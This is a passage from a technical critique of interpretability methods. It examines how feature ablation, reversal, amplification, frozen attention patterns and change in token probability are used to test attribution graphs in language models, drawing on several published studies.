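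Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Reversing the "say _A" group, which promotes an A as the second letter, by multiplying it by −1 had only a minor effect on the logit for "DAG", while multiplying it by −5 had a visible one. They attribute the weak result partly to the group's size, since it contains one feature and the "say D_" group contains six. The group's influence is also indirect, because it passes through another group that promotes "DA". Applying the same factor to every group therefore produces effects that depend on how finely the dictionary has split each concept as well as on how much the concept matters.

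A large k has the opposite problem: it puts the model in states that it rarely or never encountered in training. For example, the final normalization step, which enlarges the other contributions after an ablation, shrinks them after an amplification. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 2, at right angles to everything else in the residual stream, which has length 10. After normalization to length 1, the two parts have these sizes:

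| k | Feature's part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the activation by 5 makes the feature's part only 3.6 times as strong and weakens everything else by 28%. Multiplying it by 20 makes the feature's part less than five times as strong and reduces everything else to about a quarter of its strength. Ablation strengthens everything else by only 2%. A strongly amplified feature can therefore lower the target's probability even if it favors the target, because it weakens other information that the prediction depends on.

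Models may also use this effect without intervention. In many transformers, including the 18-layer model, the residual vector's length grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that layers use this growth to mask old information by writing new information at a larger scale, instead of deleting the old.

Thresholds in later layers cause a different distortion. Suppose a later feature has the activation ReLU(z − 3), where z is the toy feature's activation. When z is 2, the later feature is inactive. Ablating the toy feature or multiplying it by 1.5 leaves the later feature inactive, since the multiplication only raises z to 3. Multiplying by 5 raises z to 10 and the later feature's activation to 7. The experimenter may then see a large effect from a computation that the model never performed on the original prompt.

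Amplifying a feature can raise the target token's probability by turning off a later feature that suppresses it, but this effect has a limit. Suppose the amplified feature has activation z = 2 and the later feature has activation ReLU(4 − z). Doubling z turns the later feature off, so increasing k beyond 2 has no further effect through it.

The decoder vector may also be slightly wrong. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the direction the model uses, each unit of activation includes about 0.44 units in some unrelated direction. Ablating the toy feature removes about 0.9 units in that unrelated direction, while multiplying the feature by 5 adds about 3.5. The larger change is more likely to push some unrelated later feature over its threshold.

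We have good reason to doubt that decoder vectors are precise. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. If features correspond to something definite in the model, both transcoders should learn them. With dictionaries of a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors). A different type of transcoder did better, with about 67,000 matches in a dictionary of 262,000, but most features still had no close match. The effect of amplifying an unmatched feature may therefore reflect the training run as much as the model.

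Experiments on image generators show that large factors can be very destructive. Mazur and colleagues tried to make such a model produce objects in unusual colors, like a white stop sign, by multiplying features for red by −80. They used eight prompts with 30 random seeds each, and an annotator labeled the images without knowing which intervention produced them.

| Features multiplied by −80 | Requested color | Object destroyed |
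|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| The red feature and three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |
| The red feature and three chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |

Multiplying the red feature alone by −80 did no visible damage to the object, but multiplying four features by −80 could destroy the object in most images. Even the group from the attribution graph destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry. So no single value of k is safe for every feature or group. If the annotators had recorded only whether the red disappeared, the contrast-based group would have looked best, since only 0.8% of its images were still red.

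Using different factors for different features also makes their effects hard to compare. In another experiment, multiplying dog features by −60 on dog prompts produced a cat in 2.8% of images. Multiplying the dog features by −20 and a cat-suppressing feature by −30 produced a cat in 36.1%. Including the cat-suppressing feature probably helped, but Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that changing the dog features' factor from −60 to −20 may have helped too.

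One simple precaution is to compare kz with the feature's highest activation on a large body of ordinary text, which researchers usually already have from labeling the feature. If the toy feature's maximum is 6, multiplying its activation of 2 by 3 reaches the maximum, and multiplying it by 5 exceeds the maximum by 67%. A feature with the same maximum but an activation of 0.5 would reach only 2.5 at k = 5. A fixed multiplier therefore pushes strongly active features furthest out of range, and these are often the ones that attribution graphs select. The model's state may still be abnormal when each feature stays below its maximum, since ten features may never all be near their maximums at once. Mao and colleagues, who amplify ten features by a factor of five, report that amplifying the Write and Read circuits was fragile in the full memory system.

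### Reversal as an alternative to ablation

In most of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied features by −1 because setting them to zero was often too weak to change the output meaningfully. They describe their choice of factors as "somewhat ad-hoc" and driven by what worked. When they inserted features that were inactive on a prompt, they often needed activations well above the features' typical values. They suspect that their interventions capture the model's mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph.

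Reversing features can compensate for having found only some of the relevant ones. Suppose a mechanism adds 2.0 to the target's logit, but the experimenter has found only the features responsible for half of this. Ablating them leaves the other 1.0 in place, which may be enough to keep the target as the top prediction. Reversing them subtracts 2.0 and cancels the mechanism's whole effect. But if the experimenter had found every relevant feature, ablation would have been enough, and reversal would push the logit 2.0 below its level without the mechanism. The experimenter usually doesn't know which case applies.

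Reversal can also reveal a redundant feature that ablation misses. In the earlier example, ablating feature A alone did nothing because feature B kept the later feature, ReLU(1 − A − B), at zero. Reversing A raises the later feature to ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which lowers the logit by 2. So A can affect the output, even though removing it changes nothing while B is active. A drop after reversal is therefore weaker evidence that the model depends on a feature than a drop after ablation.

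A reversed activation also never occurs normally, because the transcoder's activations cannot be negative, but its effect can still resemble something the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match a single MLP neuron. Neurons in these models can be positive or negative, and in one well-studied Gemma dictionary a typical neuron had two matching features, one for each sign, with roughly opposite decoder vectors. Reversing one of these features would push the model in much the same direction as activating the other, so the experimenter would be adding whatever the neuron's opposite sign represents as well as removing the original feature.

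Ameisen and colleagues had to decide at which layer to stop applying each edit, because their features write to several layers. For each group of features, they chose the range of layers that suppressed the logit most. The reported drops are therefore closer to the largest effect the method can produce than to a typical one.

### Reversing digit features in 36 + 59

The best-known use of reversal involves Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, one route works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and in 9 ("_9") activate a group that responds to the combination, which then activates features for a sum ending in 5. Less precise features for numbers around 30 and around 59 lead to features for a sum near 92. The routes combine into features for a sum ending in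 95, and the model answers 95.

Multiplying the "_6" features by −1 suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, keeping the 9 in the tens place, as expected from the graph if the two routes are separate. Reversing the approximate-size features suppressed the size estimate and left the last-digit route alone.

The final 8 is harder to explain. It is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the "_9" features should produce 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the particular digits.

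The confident 98 suggests that reversing the "_6" features gave the model wrong information about the last digit, as well as removing the right information. If reversal had only removed the information about the 6, the model would probably have become uncertain about the last digit. Something like this happened after reversal of the group that responds to the combination of 6 and 9, which spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Ablating the "_6" features would help separate the two effects, because it removes the information without adding its opposite.

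Some of the agreement with the graph was also close to guaranteed. The graph's direct connections are fixed weights once the attention patterns are frozen, so reversing the "_6" features was almost certain to suppress the group they feed. The effects further along, on the features for the sum and on the answer itself, are a stronger test of the graph.

### Removal and reversal in Llama's addition features

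Shabalin and Piotrowski report the effects of both removing and reversing the same group of features, so the two can be compared directly. They studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced the ability to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder for that layer and found 87 features that write to the same small set of output directions as those neurons. The decoder vectors of 63 features aligned closely with one of the neurons, and those of the other 24 aligned less closely. They subtracted multiples of each feature's contribution from the MLP's output and measured how often the model still added correctly.

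| What they changed | Scaling factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 94.3% |
| 63 closely aligned features | 0 | 75.2% |
| 63 closely aligned features | −1 | 43.7% |
| 24 less aligned features | 0 to −3 | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 0 | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 0 | 23.6% |

Removing the 63 features lowered accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, while reversing them lowered it by 50.6. The reversal patch is only twice as large as the removal patch, but its effect was 2.6 times as large. One likely reason is that accuracy depends only on whether the right answer ranks first. A moderate patch leaves the right answer first on many prompts, and a larger patch can then displace it on many of them at once. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the features account for 50.6 points of the model's accuracy.

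Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 less aligned features are artifacts of incomplete transcoder training, because changing them had no noticeable effect at any strength they tested. But only 10 of the 24 are active on the addition prompts. Multiplying the other 14 by any factor leaves them at zero, so a stronger intervention could not have revealed anything about them.

The result for all 87 features is also difficult to reconcile with this conclusion. If the 24 less aligned features did nothing, removing them along with the other 63 should have left accuracy at about 75.2%, but it fell to 30.6%. Unless the two measurements differed in some other way, the 24 matter once the 63 are gone, as expected if they partly duplicate the 63. Removing the 63 first and then varying the scaling factor on the 10 active features that remain would test this directly.

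## Holding attention patterns fixed

Editing a feature can change both the information a later attention layer moves between token positions (OV) and the positions it reads from (QK), because the layer computes both from the edited residual stream. Researchers who test attribution graphs usually let the information change but freeze attention, meaning they keep every attention pattern at its value from the unedited run.

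An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the unedited prompt and store the attention pattern of every head in every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and add the feature's patch to the MLP output, as in any other ablation or amplification.
3. At every head, ignore the newly computed query and key scores and use the stored pattern.
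4. Read off the target token's probability and subtract its probability in the unedited run.

The stored attention patterns apply only to the prompt they came from. The Write prompts that Mao and colleagues traced in Qwen-3 8B average 53 tokens. At that length, each head has 53 × 54 / 2 = 1,431 attention weights, because each token can attend to itself and every earlier token. The model has 36 layers of 32 heads, so each prompt requires storing about 1.6 million weights.

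| Part of the model | What happens to it after the edit |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Stay at their stored values |
| Information that heads move (OV) | Changes with the residual stream |
| Later MLPs | Respond, unless the experimenter also holds them |
| Normalization denominators | Respond or stay fixed, depending on the setup |
| Logits and probabilities | Change |

Suppose a head at the last position puts a weight of 0.7 on the word "Sally". If an edit changes the residual stream at "Sally", the head moves the changed information to the last position, still with a weight of 0.7. None of that weight can shift to another word, even if the edit removed the information that caused the head to attend to "Sally".

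Descriptions of these experiments usually give too little attention to the normalization denominators. Two experimenters who both froze attention could report quite different effects for the same amplification if only one also froze the denominators. In the earlier example, a feature contributes a vector of length 2 to a residual stream whose other contents have length 10, so the denominator is about 10.2. Multiplying the feature by 5 and recomputing the denominator gives the feature's part and the other contents a normalized size of 0.71 each. Holding the denominator at 10.2 gives them 0.98 each. The feature's part is then exactly five times its original size instead of 3.6 times, and the other contents keep their original size.

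Hanna and colleagues state that the circuit-tracer library freezes both attention patterns and normalization factors when it computes an attribution graph. For interventions, they specify that the default method lets later MLPs respond, but not whether the attention patterns and normalization factors stay fixed. Mao and colleagues froze attention patterns during interventions but don't say whether they also froze the normalization factors, which anyone repeating their 5-times amplification would need to know.

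### Constrained and iterative patching

The patching method, chosen separately from whether to freeze attention, determines whether later MLPs respond to an edit. In constrained patching, the experimenter picks a range of layers and computes the edited MLP outputs for that range in advance, using activations from the unedited run. The model then runs with its MLP outputs in the range clamped to these values. An edit at the start of the range therefore cannot change a feature later in the range, but MLPs after the range respond normally.

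Iterative patching, the default in circuit-tracer, removes the clamp. After each edited layer, the next layer's features take the values that the edited residual stream produces, so indirect effects spread within the range as well as beyond it. The library also offers direct-effects patching, which leaves only the feature's direct path to the output.

Suppose feature A in layer 5 adds 1.0 to the target's logit directly. It also raises the activation of feature B in layer 10 by 1.0, and B adds 0.6 to the logit per unit. Ablating A with attention frozen gives these results:

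| Method | MLPs that cannot respond | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | None | −1.6 |
| Constrained to layers 5–8 | Layers 5–8 | −1.6 |
| Constrained to layers 5–12 | Layers 5–12 | −1.0 |
| Direct effects only | All | −1.0 |

The measured effect of A depends on whether the range includes B. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group. Features for "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. As a range starting at layer 1 extends to later layers, the effect of reversing an "Analytics" feature should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the clamp covers more of the groups that would have passed the effect on.

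Ameisen and colleagues accept this drawback because clamping avoids double counting, which would be a worse problem with their cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer 1 may write to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. If part of its layer 3 output is a consequence of its layer 2 output, adding both vectors while the model runs counts that part twice. Iterative patching has to encode and decode features repeatedly, so errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking individual edges of a graph because the perturbation is less precise.

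The Qwen-3 transcoders write to one layer each, so a single feature cannot be counted twice in this way. The choice of method still matters when editing features in several layers, especially for amplification. Suppose B has an activation of 2, half of it from A, and the experimenter multiplies both by 5. The amplified A raises B to 6 before B's own edit. That edit then sets B to 10 if it multiplies B's activation from the unedited run, or to 30 if it multiplies the current activation. In circuit-tracer, the user specifies each feature's new value, so the natural procedure is to compute 10 in advance. The formula from Mao and colleagues, z ← k · z, is compatible with either. Zero ablation doesn't have this ambiguity, because zero times any activation is zero.

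### The argument for freezing attention

Researchers compute the edges of an attribution graph with attention patterns fixed, so an experiment that tests those edges should fix the patterns too. An edit can then reach the output only through the residual stream, the information that attention moves, and the MLPs. This isolates the part of the computation that the graph describes, which Mao and colleagues call the MLP pathway.

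The argument for freezing attention when testing a graph's edges is sound, within limits. Suppose a graph predicts that ablating a feature will lower a logit by 1.0, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when attention patterns are free to change. The edge may be wrong, or it may be right and a change in attention offset the rest of the drop. Freezing attention rules out the second explanation, so a mismatch is then evidence against the graph.

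This justifies freezing attention to test a graph, but not to predict how the model behaves in normal use, when its attention can respond to the edit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation results leave out any change the edit would have made to attention patterns. Mao and colleagues call fixed attention a "controlled estimand", where an estimand is the quantity an experiment sets out to measure. That description is fair if the conclusions are about the same quantity.

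Freezing attention also makes the graph's direct edges almost certain to pass the test, as with the digit features in the 36 + 59 example. In constrained patching, a direct edge cannot fail if the patching range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input.

The claim about the remaining routes holds by construction, but the normalization denominators are easy to overlook. If they change when a feature is edited, the edit can strengthen or weaken everything else in the residual stream without passing through any particular feature or value vector.

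The name "MLP pathway" is the weakest part of the argument, because MLPs cannot move information between token positions. In Qwen-3 8B, features at the positions of the retrieved memories account for 62% of the attribution in Mao and colleagues' Read graphs. The target token comes at the end of the prompt, so everything those features contribute must have traveled through attention. Some routes don't involve a later MLP at all. In the acronym graph, each group of features has a direct edge to the logit, which represents information that attention heads moved to the last position and that then went straight to the output.

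The experiment measures a feature's effect with the routing between positions fixed. Calling this an "MLP pathway" result is less accurate and could easily mislead a reader into thinking that attention played no part in it.

### How well the graph's model predicts the original

Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original by making edits, each at a single token position, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after an edit. They used three kinds of edit: adding the direction that a feature reads, adding a random direction, and perturbing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last kind closest to what the model normally encounters.

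The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across different layers and kinds of perturbation. The normalized mean squared error one layer later was about 0.4.

The cosine similarity and the error together are more informative than either alone. Let c be the cosine similarity and r the length of the replacement model's change divided by the length of the original's. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original's change, it equals

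r² − 2rc + 1

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this gives 0.4. The smallest error possible with that cosine is 0.36, at r = 0.8. One layer on, then, almost all of the error seems to come from the direction of the change, and the size is about right. (The reported figures are averages, so the formula applies only approximately.)

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization denominators are the reason effect sizes diverge so much over further layers, particularly with larger dictionaries. The local replacement model holds these denominators fixed, while in the original model they change in response to the edit. Per-layer transcoders, the kind available for Qwen-3, did about as well on the direction of effects. Their error in effect size was lower one layer after the edit, but in the largest dictionaries it then accumulated slightly faster.

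Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in the original model for this comparison. The 0.8 therefore measures how well the graph's model predicts the original when the original's attention patterns cannot change. Agreement would presumably be lower if they could, by an amount that varies between prompts, since on some prompts an edit hardly affects the attention patterns.

The same qualification probably applies to the rank correlation of 0.72 between computed influence and ablation effects. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on 20 prompts, using constrained patching from the ablated feature's layer to two layers later, a range they call arbitrary.

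### Effects that run through attention patterns

Suppose a feature's only effect is to direct a later head at the last position, which divides its attention between two earlier words. Attending fully to the relevant word would add 3 to the target's logit, and attending fully to the other would add nothing. Without the feature, both words have a score of 0, so softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. The feature raises the relevant word's score to 2 and its weight to e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, so the head adds 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 to the logit.

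When attention is free to respond, ablating the feature returns the weight to 0.5 and the contribution to 1.5, so the logit falls by 1.14. When attention is frozen, the weight stays at 0.88 and the logit doesn't change. This is the same result as for a feature that the model never uses, and testing more prompts would not distinguish the two.

Few real features are likely to be this pure. Suppose the feature also supplies 1 of the 3 units of information at the relevant word. There are now four runs to compare:

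| Run | Weight on the relevant word | Information there | Contribution to the logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.88 | 3 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Feature ablated, attention free | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | −1.64 |
| Feature ablated, attention frozen | 0.88 | 2 | 1.76 | −0.88 |
| Feature kept, pattern from the ablated run | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 | −1.14 |

Judea Pearl gave these quantities their standard definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In his example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The total effect is the whole change in the disease from taking the drug. The natural direct effect is the change if patients took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change if patients didn't take the drug but took as much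 aspirin as they would have with it.

Attention patterns mediate part of an edited feature's effect. Ablating the feature while letting the patterns change measures the total effect, −1.64. Ablating it with the patterns frozen measures the natural direct effect, −0.88, which covers every route except those through attention patterns. Keeping the feature but substituting the patterns from the ablated run measures the natural indirect effect, −1.14.

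The direct and indirect effects each take one extra run to measure in a language model, whereas they are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to −2.02, while the total effect is −1.64. The two losses overlap by 0.38 because losing information at a word matters less when the head also pays less attention to that word. Subtracting the frozen result from the free one therefore gives −0.76, the further change from letting attention respond after the feature has been removed, rather than the natural indirect effect. Either value is a reasonable measure of how much of the effect runs through attention, so a researcher has to specify which one they mean.

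Frozen and free results can even have opposite signs. Suppose a feature again supplies 1 of the 3 units at the relevant word, but lowers that word's attention score from 2 to 0. With the feature present, the head adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the logit. Ablating it with attention frozen leaves 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, a fall of 0.5. With attention free, the weight rises to 0.88 and the head adds 1.76, a rise of 0.26. The frozen result would suggest that the feature supports the answer, although ablating it with attention free raises the answer's logit.

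The word "direct" has a narrower meaning in work on attribution graphs. Hanna and colleagues use "direct effect" for the effect along a single edge, which excludes anything that passes through another feature. They use "total effect" for the change through all pathways when a feature is set to zero. An ablation with attention frozen and later MLPs free falls between the two, because it includes chains of features but leaves out changes in attention patterns.

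The argument for freezing attention is stronger when the experimenter amplifies a feature. Multiplying the pure attention-directing feature by 5 raises the relevant word's score from 2 to 10 and its attention weight to more than 0.9999. This calculation ignores normalization, which would reduce the effect. If the feature pointed to an irrelevant word, the head would attend almost entirely to that word, and the target's probability might collapse for reasons that have little to do with the feature's normal role. Freezing attention prevents this and makes the result easier to interpret, but the model can no longer respond to the amplified feature as it normally would.

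### Prompts where attention does the interesting work

According to the graph, the word "National" in the acronym prompt has hardly any influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns. This is plausible, because the prompt already contains the "N", and the model has to work out which words still need a letter. But they didn't test it, and "National" may simply matter little once the "N" is there. Ablating the "National" features while letting the attention patterns change would help distinguish these explanations. If Ameisen and colleagues are right, the heads that normally attend to "Digital" should distribute their attention differently, and the probability of "DAG" should fall.

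In the text about Aunt Sally, attention heads attend to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt" and the current word is also "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for this prompt has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph omits the match between the two "Aunts" because the match determined where the heads attended, which the graph treats as fixed. Ablating the features for the first "Aunt" under frozen attention should therefore have little effect on the answer, although without that word the heads would have no basis for attending to "Sally".

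Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They later found three features that seem to fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspect that the features mark the correct option so that later heads attend to it, but they describe much of this account as conjecture. If it is right, an intervention with frozen attention would miss the features' main effect.

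In these examples, researchers inferred the role of attention from what a graph lacked. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) examined the attention heads directly. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that respond to whether a model recognizes the name of a person or thing. Strengthening these features could make a model refuse a question about a famous athlete or invent facts about a nonexistent one. They also found that the features disrupted the attention of later heads that normally move facts about the entity to the last token.

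With attention frozen, a head would keep its stored pattern and go on retrieving the facts, so an experimenter who strengthened an "unknown entity" feature would miss that disruption. They might still see some effect, since the feature can also act directly on later features. Anthropic's researchers found such a direct route in Haiku, where features for known entities suppress features for being unable to answer. The same behavior may therefore depend on both routes, and an experiment with frozen attention would find only the direct one. However, the two studies used different models and dictionaries, so nobody has yet shown how much each route contributes within a single model.

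### Tracing what directs attention

The score that a head gives to a pair of positions is, apart from a constant scale, the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Each of these is a linear function of the residual stream at its position once the normalization denominators are fixed. If the stream at the reading position is a sum of feature vectors u_i with activations a_i, and the stream at the other position is a sum of vectors v_j with activations b_j, then

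score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · M v_j)

Here M is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Each term comes from a pair of features, one at each position. For "Aunt Sally", one would expect a large term for the pair "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". Any part of the stream that the features fail to reconstruct adds terms in which an unlabeled error replaces one or both features.

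Ameisen and colleagues suggested this decomposition as a possible remedy and noted its main difficulty. With about a hundred active features at each position, one head has about 10,000 terms for each pair of positions. The interesting behavior may also be spread over several heads, so looking at one head at a time could be misleading.

A group at Anthropic developed the idea in *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025), which calls the terms QK attributions. The method adds information that an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out, namely which features made a head attend where it did. However, it explains only the attention scores, and the pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A feature that adds 2 to one word's score may change the pattern a lot if another word's score is only slightly lower, or hardly at all if the head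 already attends almost entirely to the word whose score was raised.

Researchers could also use QK attributions before a frozen ablation to estimate whether freezing attention will matter. Setting a feature to zero removes every term that contains it, so adding up those terms shows which attention scores would have changed if attention were free. If none would have changed much, freezing attention probably makes little difference. This estimate misses any effect that passes through other features before reaching the scores. Running the ablation again with attention free is cruder but includes those indirect effects.

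### What frozen attention means for the null results at 0.6B

Mao and colleagues were right to limit their null results for Write and Read in Qwen-3 0.6B to the pathway they traced, because their transcoders cover only the MLPs, their graphs contain no attention heads, and their interventions cannot change attention patterns. A feature that directs attention could have had a large effect that their method missed.

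Freezing attention makes no difference to a feature in the last layer, because no attention layer comes after it. The further a feature is from the end, the more heads it could have redirected. In the 4B model, 25 of the 30 most recurrent Write features are in the last four layers, with at most three attention layers after them. In the 0.6B model, 14 of the 30 are in layers 18 to 22 (counting from 0 to 27), with between five and nine attention layers after them. Freezing attention could therefore hide more of an effect in the 0.6B model, where the null results are.

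The tasks themselves add to this concern. To answer a question from retrieved memories, a model has to find the right words among them, which is largely what attention does. The stored pattern comes from a run in which the model succeeded, so it probably already points at the answer. If so, ablating features while keeping that pattern doesn't test whether the model can find the answer without them. Write is similar, because the model has to pick out facts from a conversation. In Manage, the model chooses one of four operations, which may depend less on finding a particular word.

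Part of what Mao and colleagues call "control before content" may therefore be a difference in how the operations work. Manage features might act mainly through the information that heads carry, while content features in the small model might act mainly by changing where the heads attend. The published results don't show this, and there is some evidence against a strong version of it. Write and Read features have large effects in the 4B model under the same frozen protocol, so content operations don't depend only on changes in attention patterns. For the explanation to hold, the small model would have to handle them differently.

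Mao and colleagues also leave the restriction to the traced pathway out of their broader conclusions. They infer that small models route memory decisions before they can reliably extract or ground facts. This is a claim about what the models can do, but an ablation with frozen attention measures which features an output depends on when the routing between positions is fixed. The small model's lower scores for recalling facts and answering questions are more direct evidence about its abilities. To support the claim about its internal features, Mao and colleagues could repeat the ablations on the same 60 prompts per operation without freezing attention, which would take little compute compared with the attribution graphs they have already made.

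### New tokens have no stored patterns

Freezing the attention patterns from the unedited run of the prompt works for predicting only one next token. Once the edited model adds that token to the text, the new position needs its own attention weights, and the unedited run has none for it. Letting the unedited model continue doesn't solve the problem, because it may write a different token. If it writes "Austin" where the edited model writes "Sacramento", its attention pattern for the next position is computed from a different text.

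One way around this is to have the unedited model write a full answer, store the attention patterns for the prompt and answer together, and then measure how the edit changes the probability of each token in that answer. This keeps attention frozen throughout but cannot show what the edited model would have written. The alternative is to freeze only the patterns within the prompt and compute new ones for each generated token. The attention heads then compare new queries with keys from the edited prompt, so the edit can affect the new patterns.

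Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") and multiplied its features for Spanish by −2 while it generated a continuation. The unedited model continued in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA", and the edited model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This change of language accumulates over several tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, so it can't be compared directly with a change in the probability of one token under frozen attention.

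Mao and colleagues measured causal gaps on one token with attention frozen, while their fact-recall scores come from the full memory system, which has to write complete facts and answers. They don't specify how they treated attention in the full system, but attention patterns stored from the prompt could not have covered the text generated after it.

| Model | Write gap, one token, attention frozen | Fact recall, unedited | Fact recall, Write and Read features at zero |
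|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | .697 | .838 | .794 |
| Qwen-3 8B | .224 | .900 | .240 |

In the one-token test, ablation affects the 4B model much more than the 8B model, but it hardly affects the 4B model's fact recall, while the 8B model's recall collapses. Attention could explain this, but so could the choice of features, because the full-system experiment used a larger set, chosen to cover 80% of the attribution, and ablated Write and Read features together. The one-token test may also overstate the damage to the 4B model, since a model can lose its preferred first word and still record the right fact in other words. Repeating the one-token test with the larger set of features, once with attention frozen and once without, would separate the effect of attention from the effect of the feature set.

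## Change in token probability as the measure of effect

Mao and colleagues summarize each intervention with one number per prompt, the change in the probability of the target token:

Δp = p_after(y*) − p_before(y*)

The target y* is the undisturbed model's top prediction, and it stays the same even if another token becomes more likely after the intervention. If ablating a set of features gives a Δp of −0.3, the probability of y* has fallen by 30 percentage points. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, instead subtract the ablated probability from the original one, so a positive value in their study means the probability fell.

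The experimenter has to choose the target token before the intervention. When Deng and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B for the Spanish word for "love", its top token was "Amor" at 41%. After they zeroed a group of features associated with Spanish, the top token was "Love" at 42%. The model had stopped translating and the probability of "Amor" had fallen to less than 3%, but comparing the top probabilities would have shown almost no change.

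### Getting the decision into one token

Δp covers a single token, so the experimenter has to find a position where that token matters. In mem0, the model replies in JSON. If a prompt stopped just before the reply, the next token would almost certainly be a brace, whatever the model was about to decide. Ablating or amplifying a feature that determined the decision could then leave that token's probability unchanged.

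Mao and colleagues avoid this by ending each prompt partway through the reply. The Manage prompt, for instance, stops right after the opening quotation mark of the field that names the operation. They also discard prompts for which the model's top prediction is still punctuation.

Change in token probability (Δp) works best for Manage, because the next token settles the decision. The Write prompt already contains the command to store a fact and the fact's first word, "User", so the next token is usually a verb. If the top token is "is", as in "User is planning a trip to Hawaii", an intervention that shifts probability to "plans" lowers the target's probability without changing the fact. An intervention could also leave the verb alone and change the destination several tokens later, which Δp would not measure. Because the prompt commits the model to storing something, the test also doesn't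 cover mem0's option of skipping a conversation that contains nothing worth keeping.

The probability of one answer can also be split among several tokens. In the "love" example, "Amor" had 41% and lowercase "amor" another 19%, so an intervention could produce a Δp of −0.2 just by changing the capitalization. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for tasks in which any sufficiently large two-digit number is right, and subtracts the total probability of the numbers that are too small.

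A feature may also have been selected for its effect on a different token from the one measured. Mao and colleagues compute each attribution graph for up to five tokens, enough to cover 80% of the probability, but they measure Δp only on the top token. If the top token has a probability of 45% and the runner-up 40%, a feature may enter the graph because it supports the runner-up. Ablating that feature would raise the top token's probability.

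### How a logit shift becomes a change in probability

Let z be the target's logit and R the sum of e^(logit) over all the other tokens. The softmax function gives

p = e^z / (e^z + R)

If the other logits stay fixed, so does R, and differentiating with respect to z gives

dp/dz = e^z R / (e^z + R)² = p(1 − p)

A small shift s in the target's logit therefore changes its probability by

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · s

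The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so the same small shift has about 1/25 of the effect it has at p = 0.5.

Ablating or amplifying the toy feature shifts the logit too far for this approximation, but the exact change is easy to compute from the odds, p/(1 − p). Here the odds equal e^z/R, so adding s to the logit z multiplies them by e^s. At p = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1. Ablation multiplies them by e^−1 ≈ 0.37, which gives 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.768.

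| Starting probability | Ablation (logit −1), small-change rule | Ablation, exact Δp | 5-times amplification (logit +4), exact Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −0.017 | +0.010 |
| 0.90 | −0.090 | −0.132 | +0.098 |
| 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.231 | +0.482 |
| 0.10 | −0.090 | −0.061 | +0.758 |

The feature has the same effect on the logit in every row, but Δp varies by a factor of almost 14 for ablation and more than 75 for amplification.

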